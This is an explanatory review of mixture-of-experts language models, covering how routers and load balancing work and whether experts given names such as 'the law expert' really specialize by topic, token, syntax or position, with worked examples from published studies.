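# Do Experts Named for a Concept Specialize in It? Evidence from Sparse Models

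## How sparse models use experts, and how experts get their names

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network in which some layers hold many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and send each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) to only a few of them. Engineers call these models sparse because most of the network is unused for any one token. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) describes the sparse design as standard in large language models. The largest V4 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3%, on each token (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

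People give experts names such as "the law expert", "the code expert" or "the social-reasoning expert". These names describe what a subnetwork supposedly does, and they can be wrong. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, write that the nature of expert specialization "remains controversial". Some researchers tie experts to domains, meaning broad topics or sources of text such as law, mathematics or code. Others tie them to particular tokens or to grammar. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "specializes" means.

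### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which carry one vector per token from layer to layer. This vector, the hidden state, represents the token in its context, so "bank" soon has a different hidden state in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. A dense transformer layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network with $N$ of them.

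For each token the layer does the following:

- The router, a small learned function, takes the hidden state $x$ and computes one score per expert.
- The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
- It turns the scores of the chosen experts into positive weights $g_i$, and sets $g_i = 0$ for every expert it skipped.
- Each chosen expert computes an output vector $E_i(x)$, and the layer adds these up in proportion to their weights.

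In symbols,

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i E_i(x).$$

The layer then adds $y$ to the hidden state and passes the result on. The next MoE layer has its own router and its own experts, so expert 17 in one layer and expert 17 in another have only the number in common. The usual router takes only the hidden state as input, with no separate label for the text's topic.

The number of experts varies widely between models. OLMoE, an open research model released with its training data (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*), has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 of them per token. The test model in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) has 256 routed experts per layer and uses 6 per token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. It has 48 such layers, so there are more than 12,000 routed experts to name.

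Suppose a small layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and the router gives a token the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The layer keeps experts 1 and 2, then computes their weights with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to each kept score and divides by the total. Here $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) uses this order, selecting the experts before applying the softmax. OLMoE applies the softmax to all the scores before selecting the experts, which would give weights of 0.64 and 0.24 here. The ratio between the two weights is the same either way.

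Going by the weights, expert 1 matters almost three times as much as expert 2 for this token. But the weights multiply output vectors, and those have lengths of their own. Let expert 1's output have length 1 and expert 2's length 5. After weighting, expert 1 adds a vector of length 0.73 to the sum and expert 2 adds one of length 1.34. The expert with the lower score contributes nearly twice as much. (The weights differ by a factor of $e$, so any output more than about 2.7 times as long would have reversed the order.)

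Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) note in *The Expert Strikes Back* that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, and its output may still be close to zero. They therefore measure contribution as $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, the length of the weighted output, which is the quantity just computed. Length is also imperfect, since two long outputs can point in opposite directions and partly cancel, but it reflects what the layer does better than a count of selections.

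### Load balancing

Routers tend to keep choosing the same few experts unless training includes load balancing, which pushes them to spread tokens evenly. Shazeer and colleagues observed this and attributed it to a feedback loop in which experts that get more tokens learn faster, so the router selects them more often. In one of their tests, on a layer of 256 experts without load balancing, the busiest expert received about 18 times the average load. Load balancing reduced that to between 1.1 and 1.5 times and cut perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 39.8 to about 35.6.

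*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) sets out the two common remedies. One adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. Suppose four experts, with each token going to one of them. If each expert takes a quarter of the tokens, with average probability a quarter, the penalty is 1. If one expert takes everything with certainty, it is 4. The other remedy leaves the objective alone and adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score before the top-$k$ choice, lowering it for overloaded experts and raising it for idle ones.

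The bias method shows why an expert's selection is imperfect evidence about subject matter. In the example above, adding a bias of −1.5 to expert 2 lowers its score from 1 to −0.5, so expert 3 replaces it even though the token has not changed. Researchers disagree about how far such pressure keeps experts from matching human categories.

Some routing does not depend on context. In its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4 selects experts with a fixed hash function of each token's ID, so a token goes to the same experts whatever text it appears in. If the hash happens to send one expert a few words that lawyers use often, that expert might receive an unusually large share of legal text, and an analyst counting selections could mistake it for a law expert.

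### Where the word "expert" came from

The term "expert" and the hope that experts would divide the labor go back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991). The paper addressed interference, which occurs when one network learns several subtasks and the changes that help with one tend to spoil another. It proposed several small "expert" networks and a gating network, the forerunner of the router, to decide which expert should handle each case. An earlier system had trained each expert on a subtask chosen beforehand, but Jacobs and colleagues wanted the division to emerge in training. They scored each expert on the whole answer, rather than scoring a blend of all the experts' answers as previous work had, and this pushed the system toward using one expert per case.

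They tested it on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers. The vowels form two easily confused pairs, and some experts learned to separate one pair while others separated the other. The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size and were just as accurate. In every run, all but two or three of the experts ended up almost unused.

A companion paper, *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, contains an early case of naming by inspection. Nowlan and Hinton (1991) trained mixtures on ten vowels and then grouped the cases by the expert that the gate selected most strongly. When the gate received the speaker's identity, the groups fell roughly into men, women and children. The reported percentages imply that one expert's group contained 13 of the 15 children and 8 of the 28 women, so "the child expert" would be a natural name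 for it but would misdescribe 8 of its 21 speakers. When the gate received only sound frequencies, the groups followed the position of the tongue.

Shazeer and colleagues brought the idea to large language models for a different reason. The number of parameters limits how much a network can learn, and in a dense network every added parameter increases the computation for every token. Sparse experts let a model add parameters with less extra computation per token, and the largest models in the 2017 paper had up to 137 billion parameters in their expert layers. Efficiency has been the main motive since. Li and colleagues used over 2,000 training runs to find the best number and size of experts. They compared the options by how well the models predicted text, and no step in the procedure assigned an expert a subject.

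Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, use the term Specialisation Hypothesis for the idea that sparse models work well because different experts handle different parts of the data or different types of computation. This could be true even if no expert handles anything that a person would recognize or have a word for.

### Who names an expert, and from what

Sometimes a designer picks the name before training. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, divide the layers of a pretrained model into four expert modules modeled on brain networks, and use a training curriculum meant to make each module fit its role. EPFL, the Swiss university where much of the work took place, lists the roles as language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) fixes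 six domains in advance, which determine each expert's prompts, its fine-tuning data and the brain region it should resemble. One of the six covers "abstract concepts, meaning and values". Values in this sense are a subject matter, which is different from values as stable dispositions to favor some outcomes or ways of acting over others. A component could process a lot of text about honesty without making a model more honest.

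Designers also use "expert" more loosely to refer to whole models. DeepSeek trained separate models for areas such as mathematics and coding, called them experts, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. These models are not subnetworks in a layer, so we can't infer anything from their names about the expert subnetworks in a sparse model.

More often, an analyst names the expert after training, based on routing counts. The analyst runs text of known origin through the model and computes each expert's routing share, the fraction of tokens for which the router selects it. In OLMoE, where the router selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, perfectly even routing would give every expert a share of 12.5%. A hypothetical expert with a share of 40% on scientific papers and 12% on everything else would probably be called "the science expert". Muennighoff and colleagues report both domain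 specialization and vocabulary specialization from analyses of this kind, but the two are hard to distinguish because scientific papers contain many scientific words.

Shazeer and colleagues had done something similar for a few of the 2,048 experts in a translation model, listing the contexts where each expert had the highest routing weights. One list was full of "researchers" and "innovation". Another consisted mostly of the article "a" in phrases like "plays a central". Lists like these show an expert's most distinctive inputs but omit its more typical ones.

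In the newest practice, a language model writes the name. Herbst and colleagues find the 20 text sequences in which an expert's contribution peaks highest, add the words that its output makes more likely at those peaks, and ask a model for a one-sentence description. A second model then receives the description with ten passages in which the expert was active and ten in which other experts were, and judges which passages fit. This yields labels such as "Closing LaTeX environments" (LaTeX is a typesetting language) and a score for each. A high score means that the label helps to predict where the expert is active. It does not show whether the sparse model would do worse at LaTeX without the expert, and Herbst and colleagues advise treating labels as tentative until someone has tested them by ablation, which means switching a component off and measuring what changes.

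Lasy and colleagues build their descriptions from smaller pieces because single units in a network are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Researchers train a separate tool, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate these concepts. It maps an activation vector to a much longer list of numbers, sets all but a few of them to zero, and rebuilds the original vector from the rest. Training minimizes the error of the rebuilt vector. Since only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognizable property of the input, such as citations of court cases. Researchers call the direction that goes with an entry a feature. Features also come without names, so a person or a language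 model has to look at the texts that activate one and say what they have in common.

### Four things "specializes" can mean

Suppose someone reports that an expert specializes in legal text. The report could mean any of these:

- The router selects the expert for legal text. Its routing share there is higher than on other text.
- The expert contributes to legal text. When the model reads law, the expert's weighted output makes up a large part of what the layer computes.
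- Legal text needs the expert. Performance on law drops when an experimenter ablates it, and drops by more than the random-expert baseline, the effect of ablating the same number of randomly chosen experts.
- Legal text needs the expert and other abilities do not. Ablation hurts law and leaves code, arithmetic and the rest about where they were. This property is selectivity.

Each claim requires more evidence than the one before it. The worked token showed how an expert's selection and contribution can differ. An expert can also contribute a lot without being needed, if other experts or later layers supply the same information. And a model can need an expert to process legal text even if that expert has nothing to do with law. If ablating an expert lowered accuracy from 70% to 60% on both legal and coding questions, the expert might handle something as general as punctuation.

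Routing counts measure only selection, while labels like those of Herbst and colleagues start from contribution. A designer who calls a module "logic" presumably hopes it will be selective for logic, and readers will probably assume selectivity when they see any of these names. Zhou and colleagues separate the steps. They first score each neuron in an expert by multiplying its activation by the routing weight and the length of the neuron's output vector. They then ablate the top-scoring neurons to check that the model relies on them.

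An experimenter who ablates expert 2 for the token in the worked example can leave expert 1 at weight 0.73, rescale it to 1, or let the router bring in expert 3, which gives experts 1 and 3 weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The first option tests whether the model still performs well with expert 2's contribution missing, and the last tests whether it does so with a substitute. The same expert may therefore look necessary under one procedure and dispensable under another.

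## The case that experts specialize by topic

According to the topic view, training leads at least some experts to handle particular domains, so a name like "the law expert" can be accurate. This is reasonable to expect because contracts and computer programs require different knowledge, each expert can store a limited amount, and separate experts would avoid the interference that the original 1991 design was meant to prevent. Many experts may have no topic under this view, as long as the use of some depends on what a text is about. The view also predicts that this dependence grows when training allows it.

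### Routing shares in OLMoE

Muennighoff and colleagues define an expert's specialization in a domain as its routing share there, meaning the fraction of the domain's tokens for which the expert is among the top $k$. An expert with no connection to the domain should have a share near OLMoE's uniform level of 8/64, or 12.5%.

In OLMoE's first layer, the router selects one expert for nearly 100% of the tokens in scientific preprints, eight times the uniform share of 12.5%. Many experts have shares well above or below 12.5% on both preprints and code, while shares on general web text are much more even. The uneven shares on narrow domains are more informative than the even shares on web text. Web pages make up about 95% of OLMoE's training data, and load balancing pushes the router to spread their tokens across experts, so the even shares are weak evidence for the topic view.

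The pattern is weaker in some other models. Muennighoff and colleagues found shares close to uniform in Mixtral. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure to DeepSeekMoE, which uses 6 of 64 routed experts per token, so each expert would process about 9.4% of tokens if routing were uniform. Only a few experts were well above that level for any domain, and most showed little domain-specific activity, so the topic view describes at best a minority of DeepSeekMoE's experts.

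OLMoE's token tables give examples that fit this view. For each token, Muennighoff and colleagues computed how often each expert was the router's first choice. If the router chose uniformly among the 64 experts, each would come first about 1.6% of the time. In layer 7, expert 7 was the first choice for 98% of the occurrences of "Jesus", 90% of "God", 81% of "pray" and 80% of "Quran". Expert 4 took 89% of "sq" and 63% of "YR", along with other measurement tokens, and expert 3 took 91% of "brother" and 78% of "daughter".

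The percentages show where the words go but not what else expert 7 processes, so they are not enough to call it the religion expert. An expert can receive almost every "Jesus" in the data and still process mostly other tokens. With balanced loads, each expert would be the first choice for about 1.6% of all tokens, which is probably more than the share of religious words on the web. The tokens that the model tends to predict when it uses expert 7 include "sin" and "glory", but also "prince" and "rella" (perhaps from "Cinderella").

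### Room to specialize

If topic specialization helps a model, load balancing might hurt the model by limiting that specialization. The size of the effect depends on which tokens the balancing covers. Suppose a layer has four experts and uses one per token, and a training batch contains a program and a contract of 100 tokens each. If the loads must be even within each document, every expert has to take 25 tokens of the program and 25 of the contract, so none can specialize. If the loads only have to be even across the batch, two experts can take the whole program and the other two the whole contract, with each expert still processing 50 tokens.

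The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares a model of 16 billion parameters, trained with a balancing penalty on each sequence of text, with another balanced over whole batches by adjustable biases. It plots each expert's load relative to a perfectly even load, so a value of 2 would correspond to a share of 25% in OLMoE. The batch-balanced model showed stronger specialization on three domains from the Pile, a public collection of texts, but the report gives no single number for the difference.

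Batch-wise balancing also made the models slightly better at predicting text. In models with 1 billion parameters, the validation loss (prediction error on held-out text) was 2.258 with the sequence-wise penalty and 2.253 with the biases. With 3 billion parameters, the figures were 2.085 and 2.080. A batch-wise penalty also reached 2.253 in the smaller models, so the improvement seems to come from the scope of the balancing rather than from the biases. These gains would be expected if experts specialize by topic, but a looser constraint could also help for other reasons.

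Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, came closer to isolating it by designing a case where they could specify good routing in advance. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The MoE layer had 32 experts and used 4 per token, so each language could have its own group of four. When a separate classifier judged that a token clearly belonged to one language, a reference router sent it to that language's group. The router learned during training where to send digits, punctuation and other shared tokens.

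The reference router worked best when it enforced the grouping for about half of the tokens, and its validation loss was then lower than that of every learned router in the comparison. Sorting text by domain can therefore improve a model. But forcing all tokens into their language's group gave the worst results in the comparison, so even with domains this distinct, the model did better when many tokens were not assigned by domain.

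With a reference available, Falke and colleagues could measure how well a learned router separated the domains. Let $f_i$ be the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $f_i^d$ the part of that fraction that comes from domain $d$. For $E$ experts,

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} \frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}, \qquad \text{utilization} = \sum_{i=1}^{E} \min\left(f_i, \frac{1}{E}\right).$$

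Purity is the share of each expert's tokens that come from its most common domain, averaged over the experts. An expert whose tokens are 90% Thai contributes 0.9, while one whose tokens are split evenly among all eight languages contributes 0.125. Utilization adds up the experts' shares of the tokens, counting each only up to an even share, so it falls when some experts go unused. If four experts receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the tokens, an even share is 25% and utilization is 25% + 25% + 20% + 10% = 80%.

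Across 98 configurations, purity and utilization competed most when balancing applied within single sequences. Weakening the balancing raised purity and lowered utilization, with a nearly linear tradeoff between them. Balancing over as many as 64 sequences allowed high values of both, and the better combinations went with lower validation loss. Four balancing methods performed about equally well once they balanced over enough sequences. Capping the number of tokens an expert could accept, and leaving the excess unprocessed, reduced specialization.

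Falke and colleagues tested whether this held at scale by training models 35 times larger, with 9.6 billion parameters, on ordinary training data. Widening the scope from 4 to 64 sequences lowered the loss, while utilization stayed at roughly 0.96. Loss improved most on specialized material such as mathematics and scientific papers, which fits the topic view well. However, purity depends on the reference router's domains and has no direct counterpart in ordinary data, so greater specialization in the large models is inferred from their lower loss.

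*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* measures specialization with features from sparse autoencoders. It reports that specialization both rises and falls during training, and does not keep rising as models get better at predicting text.

### Amplifying a domain's experts

In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) changed the router's weights to test whether relying more on a domain's experts makes a model better at that domain. Routing shares do not measure this effect. They studied ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and concluded that each has at least one domain-specific expert for mathematics.

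They identified candidates in two steps. First, they estimated how much each token in a domain's questions affects the model's loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's input vector. They labeled the most influential tokens "domain-specific", usually between 15% and 50% of the total, and the rest "common". Then they gave each expert $e$ the score

$$g(e) = P(e \mid D)\,\bigl[P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\bigr].$$

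The first factor is the expert's routing share on the domain. The term in brackets is the proportion of the expert's tokens that are domain-specific minus the proportion that are common. An expert with a 20% share on mathematics, whose tokens are 70% domain-specific and 30% common, scores 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08.

The researchers tripled the routing weight of each model's highest-scoring expert for mathematics. This improved accuracy in all ten models, by 3% to 45%, on a sample of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. In another experiment, on four models and four science subjects, they amplified about 1% of the experts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B rose from 74.0% to 87.5% in mathematics and from 50.2% to 79.2% in chemistry, but only from 82.4% to 82.6% in physics. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 1.5 points on average.

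Experts found with MMLU-Pro questions also improved scores on two other benchmarks, so the effect isn't limited to one set of questions. Some of these gains are imprecise. The biology scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are consistent with a test of 19 questions. If the test was that small, a reported gain of 5.3 points is one extra correct answer.

The results are good evidence that amplifying a few well-chosen experts can help a model, but weaker evidence that those experts are specific to a domain, because the score $g(e)$ does not include any other domain. Suppose one expert has a 30% share on mathematics and on everything else, and 70% of its tokens are influential. It scores 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A second expert has a 15% share on mathematics and 1% elsewhere, and 80% of its tokens are influential, so it scores 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. The first expert ranks higher,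 although only the second is used more for mathematics than for other subjects. The "domain-specific" tokens have a similar problem, since a word like "not" can strongly affect the loss in any subject.

Do and colleagues compared their method with the unmodified models, with fine-tuning and with an earlier steering method called RICE. They did not compare it with amplifying the same number of randomly chosen experts, which would show whether the choice of experts matters. They also don't show how amplifying the mathematics experts affects performance on law or history questions, since their "non-target" tests cover the same subjects using other benchmarks.

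Their own checks of the settings raise further doubts. In biology, GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.4% unmodified. Amplifying the 5 or 10 highest-scoring experts lowered this to 73.6% and 73.3%, while amplifying 20 raised it to 78.7%. If the ranking picked out biology experts, we would expect the top few to help. Multiplying the weights of the 20 experts by 0.1 gave 77.0%, the same as multiplying them by 10. (Do and colleagues allow the multiplied quantity to be a raw router score, and multiplying a negative score by 0.1 would make the expert more likely to be used, so it's hard to be sure what this comparison means.)

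Amplifying an expert may also change something more general than subject knowledge. On one math competition problem, the unmodified GPT-OSS-20B tried more than 20 numerical guesses and answered incorrectly, while the steered model tested a whole-number solution and answered correctly. An expert that affects how a model searches for answers could improve scores in several sciences, even if it held no knowledge of chemistry.

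### Topic or vocabulary?

All the routing evidence above could reflect vocabulary instead of topic, since an expert that handles certain words will have a high routing share wherever those words are common. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that domain and vocabulary specialization are "closely linked". They attribute expert 4's high share on preprints and code, and its low share on books, to how often measurement terms appear in each. Expert 3, which receives many family words, has one of the three highest routing shares in its layer on books.

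They also found strong word effects inside single domains. In GitHub code, about 40% of the distinct tokens that reached expert 0 at least eight times went to it almost every time they occurred. The confound is greatest in the testbed of Falke and colleagues, who chose languages with different scripts so that the domains would be separable token by token. A router can recognize Thai from its characters without any information about the article's subject.

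The difference affects what an expert should be called. An expert that specializes in law as a topic would process a plain-language summary of a contract but not the word "court" in a report on tennis. An expert that specializes in legal words might process "court" in the tennis report but not the contract summary.

One way to separate the two is to calculate the routing share an expert would have if only words mattered. Let $r_i(x)$ be the fraction of occurrences of token $x$ for which the router selects expert $i$ in general text, and let $p_D(x)$ be the frequency of $x$ in domain $D$. The predicted share is

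$$\sum_x p_D(x)\, r_i(x).$$

Suppose 20% of the tokens in legal text are typical legal words. Suppose also that in general text the router selects a particular expert for 90% of the occurrences of those words and 15% of all other tokens. At those rates, the expert's predicted share is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30% on legal text and about 16% on general text, where legal words are rare. Word frequencies explain the whole difference, though an analyst who saw only the two shares might call this a law expert. If the actual share on legal text were 42%, the additional 12 points would need another explanation, such as the topic.

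The comparison should match the predicted words as well as the current ones. Muennighoff and colleagues found that routing in OLMoE's later layers depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the one it has just received. Unless the predicted words match too, an expert for predicting "plaintiff" could be mistaken for a law expert.

Experimenters can also hold the word fixed and vary its meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, did this with 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a target word. The word has the same sense in both sentences of some pairs and different senses in others. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Mixtral to define the word in context and recorded which experts each model used. DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of 256 routed experts per layer, and the Mixtral models use 2 of 8.

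Two random selections overlap more often when there are fewer experts, so Olson and colleagues corrected for chance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}.$$

Two random sets of 8 experts out of 256 share 8 × 8 / 256 = 0.25 experts on average. A score of 0 means chance overlap and 1 means identical selections. If DeepSeek-R1 used 6 of the same experts for both sentences, the score would be (6 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25) ≈ 0.74.

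In all three models, overlap was statistically significantly higher when the word had the same sense (p < 0.001). The difference was largest in the middle layers and increased with model size. With 1,000 pairs, though, a difference can be significant without being large, and Olson and colleagues show its size only as curves on a plot. The published version, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025), adds a test that keeps the context fixed and replaces the target word with one of similar or dissimilar meaning. Meaning again affected which experts the models used.

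These experiments rule out the simplest version of the word explanation, in which a token's identity alone determines which experts process it. They do not show that experts specialize by topic, because a preference for one sense of "bank" is much narrower than a preference for finance. The overlap score also compares whole sets of experts, so it can be high even if no single expert has a recognizable topic.

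Olson and colleagues also looked for experts tied to styles of reasoning in DeepSeek-R1, using transcripts of a simulated task in which the model had to tune the frequency of crystals to activate a reactor. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states that enter the router, and found that tokens activating the same feature often went to the same experts. For a feature active on "Wait", "probably" and "attempt", two experts were each among the five most used for eight of ten tokens. The router computes its scores from the same hidden states, so tokens that share a feature should tend to get similar scores, which makes this result less surprising. The router also often sent "reactor" and "microscope" to some of the experts it used for "Wait", so it may have used those experts heavily throughout the task.

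Translation is a stronger control for vocabulary because it changes nearly every word but keeps the subject. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that a model uses similar experts for the languages it handles well, but not for a language it handles poorly, such as Bambara. Steering a model toward the experts it uses for English raised its accuracy on Bengali mathematics problems from 77.6% to 82.4%. Shared words cannot easily explain similar routing across languages. But naming an expert for mathematics would be justified only if the model selected it more for mathematics than for other subjects in each language. Otherwise, the expert might handle ordinary sentences of any kind.

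*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* splits the hidden state into a part that determines routing and a part that doesn't affect it, and reports that in six kinds of MoE model, the second part preserves language and token identity. This is hard to reconcile with OLMoE sending "Jesus" to one expert 98% of the time, unless the word nearly always has the same function. The paper also finds that individual experts remain polysemantic, while paths, the sequences of experts that tokens pass through from layer to layer, group tokens consistently by meaning. If that is right, context affects routing much as the topic view requires, but a name like "the law expert" would fit a path better than any one expert on it.

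## The case that experts specialize by token, syntax or position

Many of the patterns that suggest topic experts would also appear if routers sorted tokens by their form. In the token view, an expert receives particular tokens wherever they occur, so a comma in a contract and a comma in a recipe go to the same expert. In the syntax view, experts specialize in grammatical classes such as verbs or punctuation. Some researchers add position, or how far into a text a token appears.

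The token and syntax views are hard to tell apart using punctuation, because there are so few punctuation marks. A word like "record", which can be a noun or a verb, is a better test. If tokens decide the routing, both uses go to the same experts, and if syntax decides it, they go to different ones.

Most of the well-known evidence dates from 2022 to 2024 and is now partly of historical interest, because it comes from models that were small or lightly trained by 2026 standards.

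### Word classes in ST-MoE

*ST-MoE* (2022) describes sparse models with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Most current language models have only a decoder. During training, the encoder received text in which placeholder tokens marked short gaps, and the decoder had to fill them in. The researchers ran a batch of text through a model with six sparse layers in each half and 32 experts per layer, then inspected the tokens that each expert received.

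Every sparse encoder layer had at least one expert that specialized in placeholders. Other encoder experts received mainly punctuation, proper names, numbers, or articles and conjunctions. The list of verbs for one expert began "died falling identified fell closed left". The researchers chose these examples from many experts with no clear pattern, so the lists do not show that such specialization is typical.

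They found no meaningful specialization in the decoder. To check this, they computed the entropy of the routing for placeholders,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{32} p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of placeholders that go to expert $i$. Entropy is 0 if one expert takes them all and about 3.5 if all 32 take equal shares. It was between 1.2 and 2.2 in the encoder layers and 3.4 in every decoder layer. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives an equivalent number of equally used experts, which is roughly 3 to 9 in the encoder and 30 in the decoder.

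The researchers suspected that the training setup caused the difference. Load balancing applied within groups of tokens, and the decoder's groups were smaller (456 tokens against 2,048) and had a higher proportion of placeholders. If placeholders made up a quarter of a group, one expert could not take them all without becoming badly overloaded.

Balancing may also explain why the experts in a multilingual version of the model did not divide the work by language. One expert, for example, received both the English "for" and the French "pour". Each balancing group usually held two to four sequences, so it covered only a few languages, and evening out the loads within the group pushed every expert to process all of those languages. But nearly every sequence contains prepositions and punctuation, so an expert can specialize in those while the loads stay even. Balancing over so few sequences therefore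 favors sorting by word class over sorting by topic or language, regardless of which would help the model more.

### Topics in Mixtral and tokens in OpenMoE

Mistral AI's Mixtral has 32 layers with 8 experts each, and every layer routes a token to 2 of its experts. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialize in subjects such as mathematics or biology. They compared the share of tokens sent to each expert across parts of the Pile dataset, in the first, middle and last layers. The shares were very similar for scientific preprints, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems.

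Jiang and colleagues also colored each token in samples of text by its first-choice expert. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. The tokens that make up "self" in Python often went to the same expert, as did those that make up "Question" in English. They concluded that the router shows some syntactic behavior. Their comparison of subjects used whole datasets, but their evidence for syntax was a few colored passages, so the Mixtral results are stronger evidence against topic experts than for syntactic experts.

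*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) made the strongest early case that experts specialize by token. Its main model had 8 billion parameters and 32 experts per sparse layer, and sent each token to 2 of them. Routing differed little between domains, although expert 21 had a slight preference for code and expert 10 for books. It differed more between natural languages, with Japanese and Korean both favoring expert 14. The pattern was clearest for single tokens. Nearly all occurrences of "an" went to a few experts, as did those of "ed", even though "ed" ends many different words. The paper called this "context-independent specialization".

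Xue and colleagues' token lists show how a topic label could be misleading. Expert 21 received much of the code and mathematics, and its most frequent tokens included the equals sign, the line break and "and". They attribute this apparent preference to how common such tokens are in code and mathematics. Some of the other lists had a grammatical theme. Expert 30's included "have", "has" and "had", and expert 31's included "can", "will" and "would".

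The test for context was weak, though, because it pooled all occurrences of a token. Suppose a router sends "ed" to expert 3 in past-tense verbs and to expert 9 in adjectives, and the two uses are equally common. The pooled counts would show "ed" going to only two of 32 experts, which looks like strong specialization by token, even though context alone determines which of the two it goes to. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, point out that the OpenMoE analysis never checked whether a token goes to the same experts in different contexts, and that it reported only one layer.

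Lists of an expert's most frequent tokens also favor the token view, because common tokens dominate them. If an expert receives 10% of a million commas and 95% of 2,000 occurrences of "plaintiff", the comma ranks first, with 100,000 occurrences to 1,900, although "plaintiff" distinguishes the expert far better. *Self-Routing* (2026) lists each expert's 20 most frequent tokens over 4.5 million positions, and finds punctuation, function words (such as "of" and "the") and numbers from the middle layers on. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) argues that such tokens are mostly noise in these lists, and that features from sparse autoencoders describe the experts better.

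Xue and colleagues repeated the token analysis on two other models and found the same concentration in DeepSeekMoE but not in Mixtral. They suggest that Mixtral's developers probably "upcycled" it, meaning they copied the feed-forward network of a trained dense model to create the experts and then continued training. Experts that start out identical may never become very different. If this is right, Mixtral's near-identical routing across subjects is weak evidence about models that were sparse from the start of training.

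### Parts of speech

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested the syntax view more systematically on six models. They used 5,000 English sentences (about 116,000 tokens) with each word labeled by part of speech, such as noun, verb or punctuation.

For each part of speech and each layer, they ranked the experts by how many tokens of that part of speech each expert processed. They then computed the percentage of those tokens that went to the top $k$ experts, where $k$ is the number of experts the model uses per token. In a separate test, they recorded each token's path through the experts and trained a small neural network to predict the token's part of speech from that path alone.

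| Model | Experts used | Top-$k$ percentage | With even routing | Accuracy from paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 0.86 |
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 0.82 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 0.75 |

These percentages are averages over layers and parts of speech, and some individual values are much higher. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two experts received 84.5% of the punctuation tokens. However, uniform routing is a lenient baseline, because the top-ranked experts always have more than an even share, and an expert that receives many tokens of every kind will rank high for several parts of speech. A stricter baseline would be the same experts' share of all tokens.

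All six networks predict part of speech from the paths less accurately than a simpler method that ignores the model and guesses each word's most common part of speech (0.91 accuracy). Antoine and colleagues reply that their networks never saw the word, so the paths must carry information about it. That is true, but a path that only identified the word would produce the same result. They also split the data by token, which means many words must have appeared in both the training and test sets, and a network could learn which paths go with "table" without detecting nouns in general. To support the claim that experts specialize by syntax rather than by token, the paths would have to predict whether "record" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence.

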